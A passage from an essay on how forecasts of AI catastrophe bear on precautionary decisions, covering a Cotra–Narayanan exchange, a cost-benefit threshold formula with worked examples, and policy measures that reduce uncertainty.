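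The dispute is partly testable. Cotra asked how Narayanan would view AI companies giving their own systems broad authority, for example over procurement, large sums of money and the work of a team leader. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR's findings at Anthropic partly meet this test, because they suggest AI was speeding up research inside the company before the effects were visible outside it. But staff described AI as mainly assisting people, which is well short of the authority Cotra asked about.

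### A higher probability and a stronger case for precaution

Even a justified increase in a risk estimate may not change what anyone should do. A researcher whom Gary Marcus had quoted on this subject explained in a comment that such a probability matters only in relation to particular decisions, since a higher one makes people willing to give up more to reduce the risk. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth its cost if

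*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*),

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *C* is the cost of the precaution, *r* is the proportion of the risk it removes and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

A surprise changes a decision only if the decision's threshold lies between the old estimate and the new one. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and a precaution removes a fifth of the risk. If the precaution costs one unit, it is worthwhile when the probability is above a threshold of 0.5%. The superforecaster at 0.38% would reject it, but would accept it after allowing for doubt and moving to 0.9%. If it costs half a unit, the threshold is 0.25%, and the superforecaster should have accepted it before any surprise. If it costs ten units, the threshold is 5%, and neither the superforecaster nor the expert at 3% should accept it.

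A larger possible loss lowers the threshold for acting without making the catastrophe more likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument with the example of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*. Like people assessing AI risk, they had no large statistical trials to draw on, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The danger is that anyone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The experts' 3% fits that description, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether such claims should count. They also argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, so a cost-benefit calculation isn't enough to justify a measure such as banning open models.

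A run of surprises can also strengthen the case for precaution without changing the probability. Someone may learn from it that warnings will come late, and conclude that a measure that takes three years has to begin now. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant used the early months of COVID-19 to distinguish cautious predictions from cautious decisions. Many people, including epidemiologists, were careful to say there was no good evidence that masks worked, but didn't suggest wearing them as a precaution in case they did.

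*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends preparing for early AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It suggests deciding in advance which events would prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* adds that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks. The risk depends on the measure, because a government can cancel an unnecessary testing programme more easily than it can make up for several years without a useful technology.

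People who disagree about the risk of extinction can most easily agree on measures that reduce uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a first-rate goal for policy, and Cotra and Narayanan both supported giving outsiders more information about how AI companies use their own systems. Someone who still puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% can favour such measures because of the forecasting record alone, while judging that record far too weak to justify a long pause in AI development.
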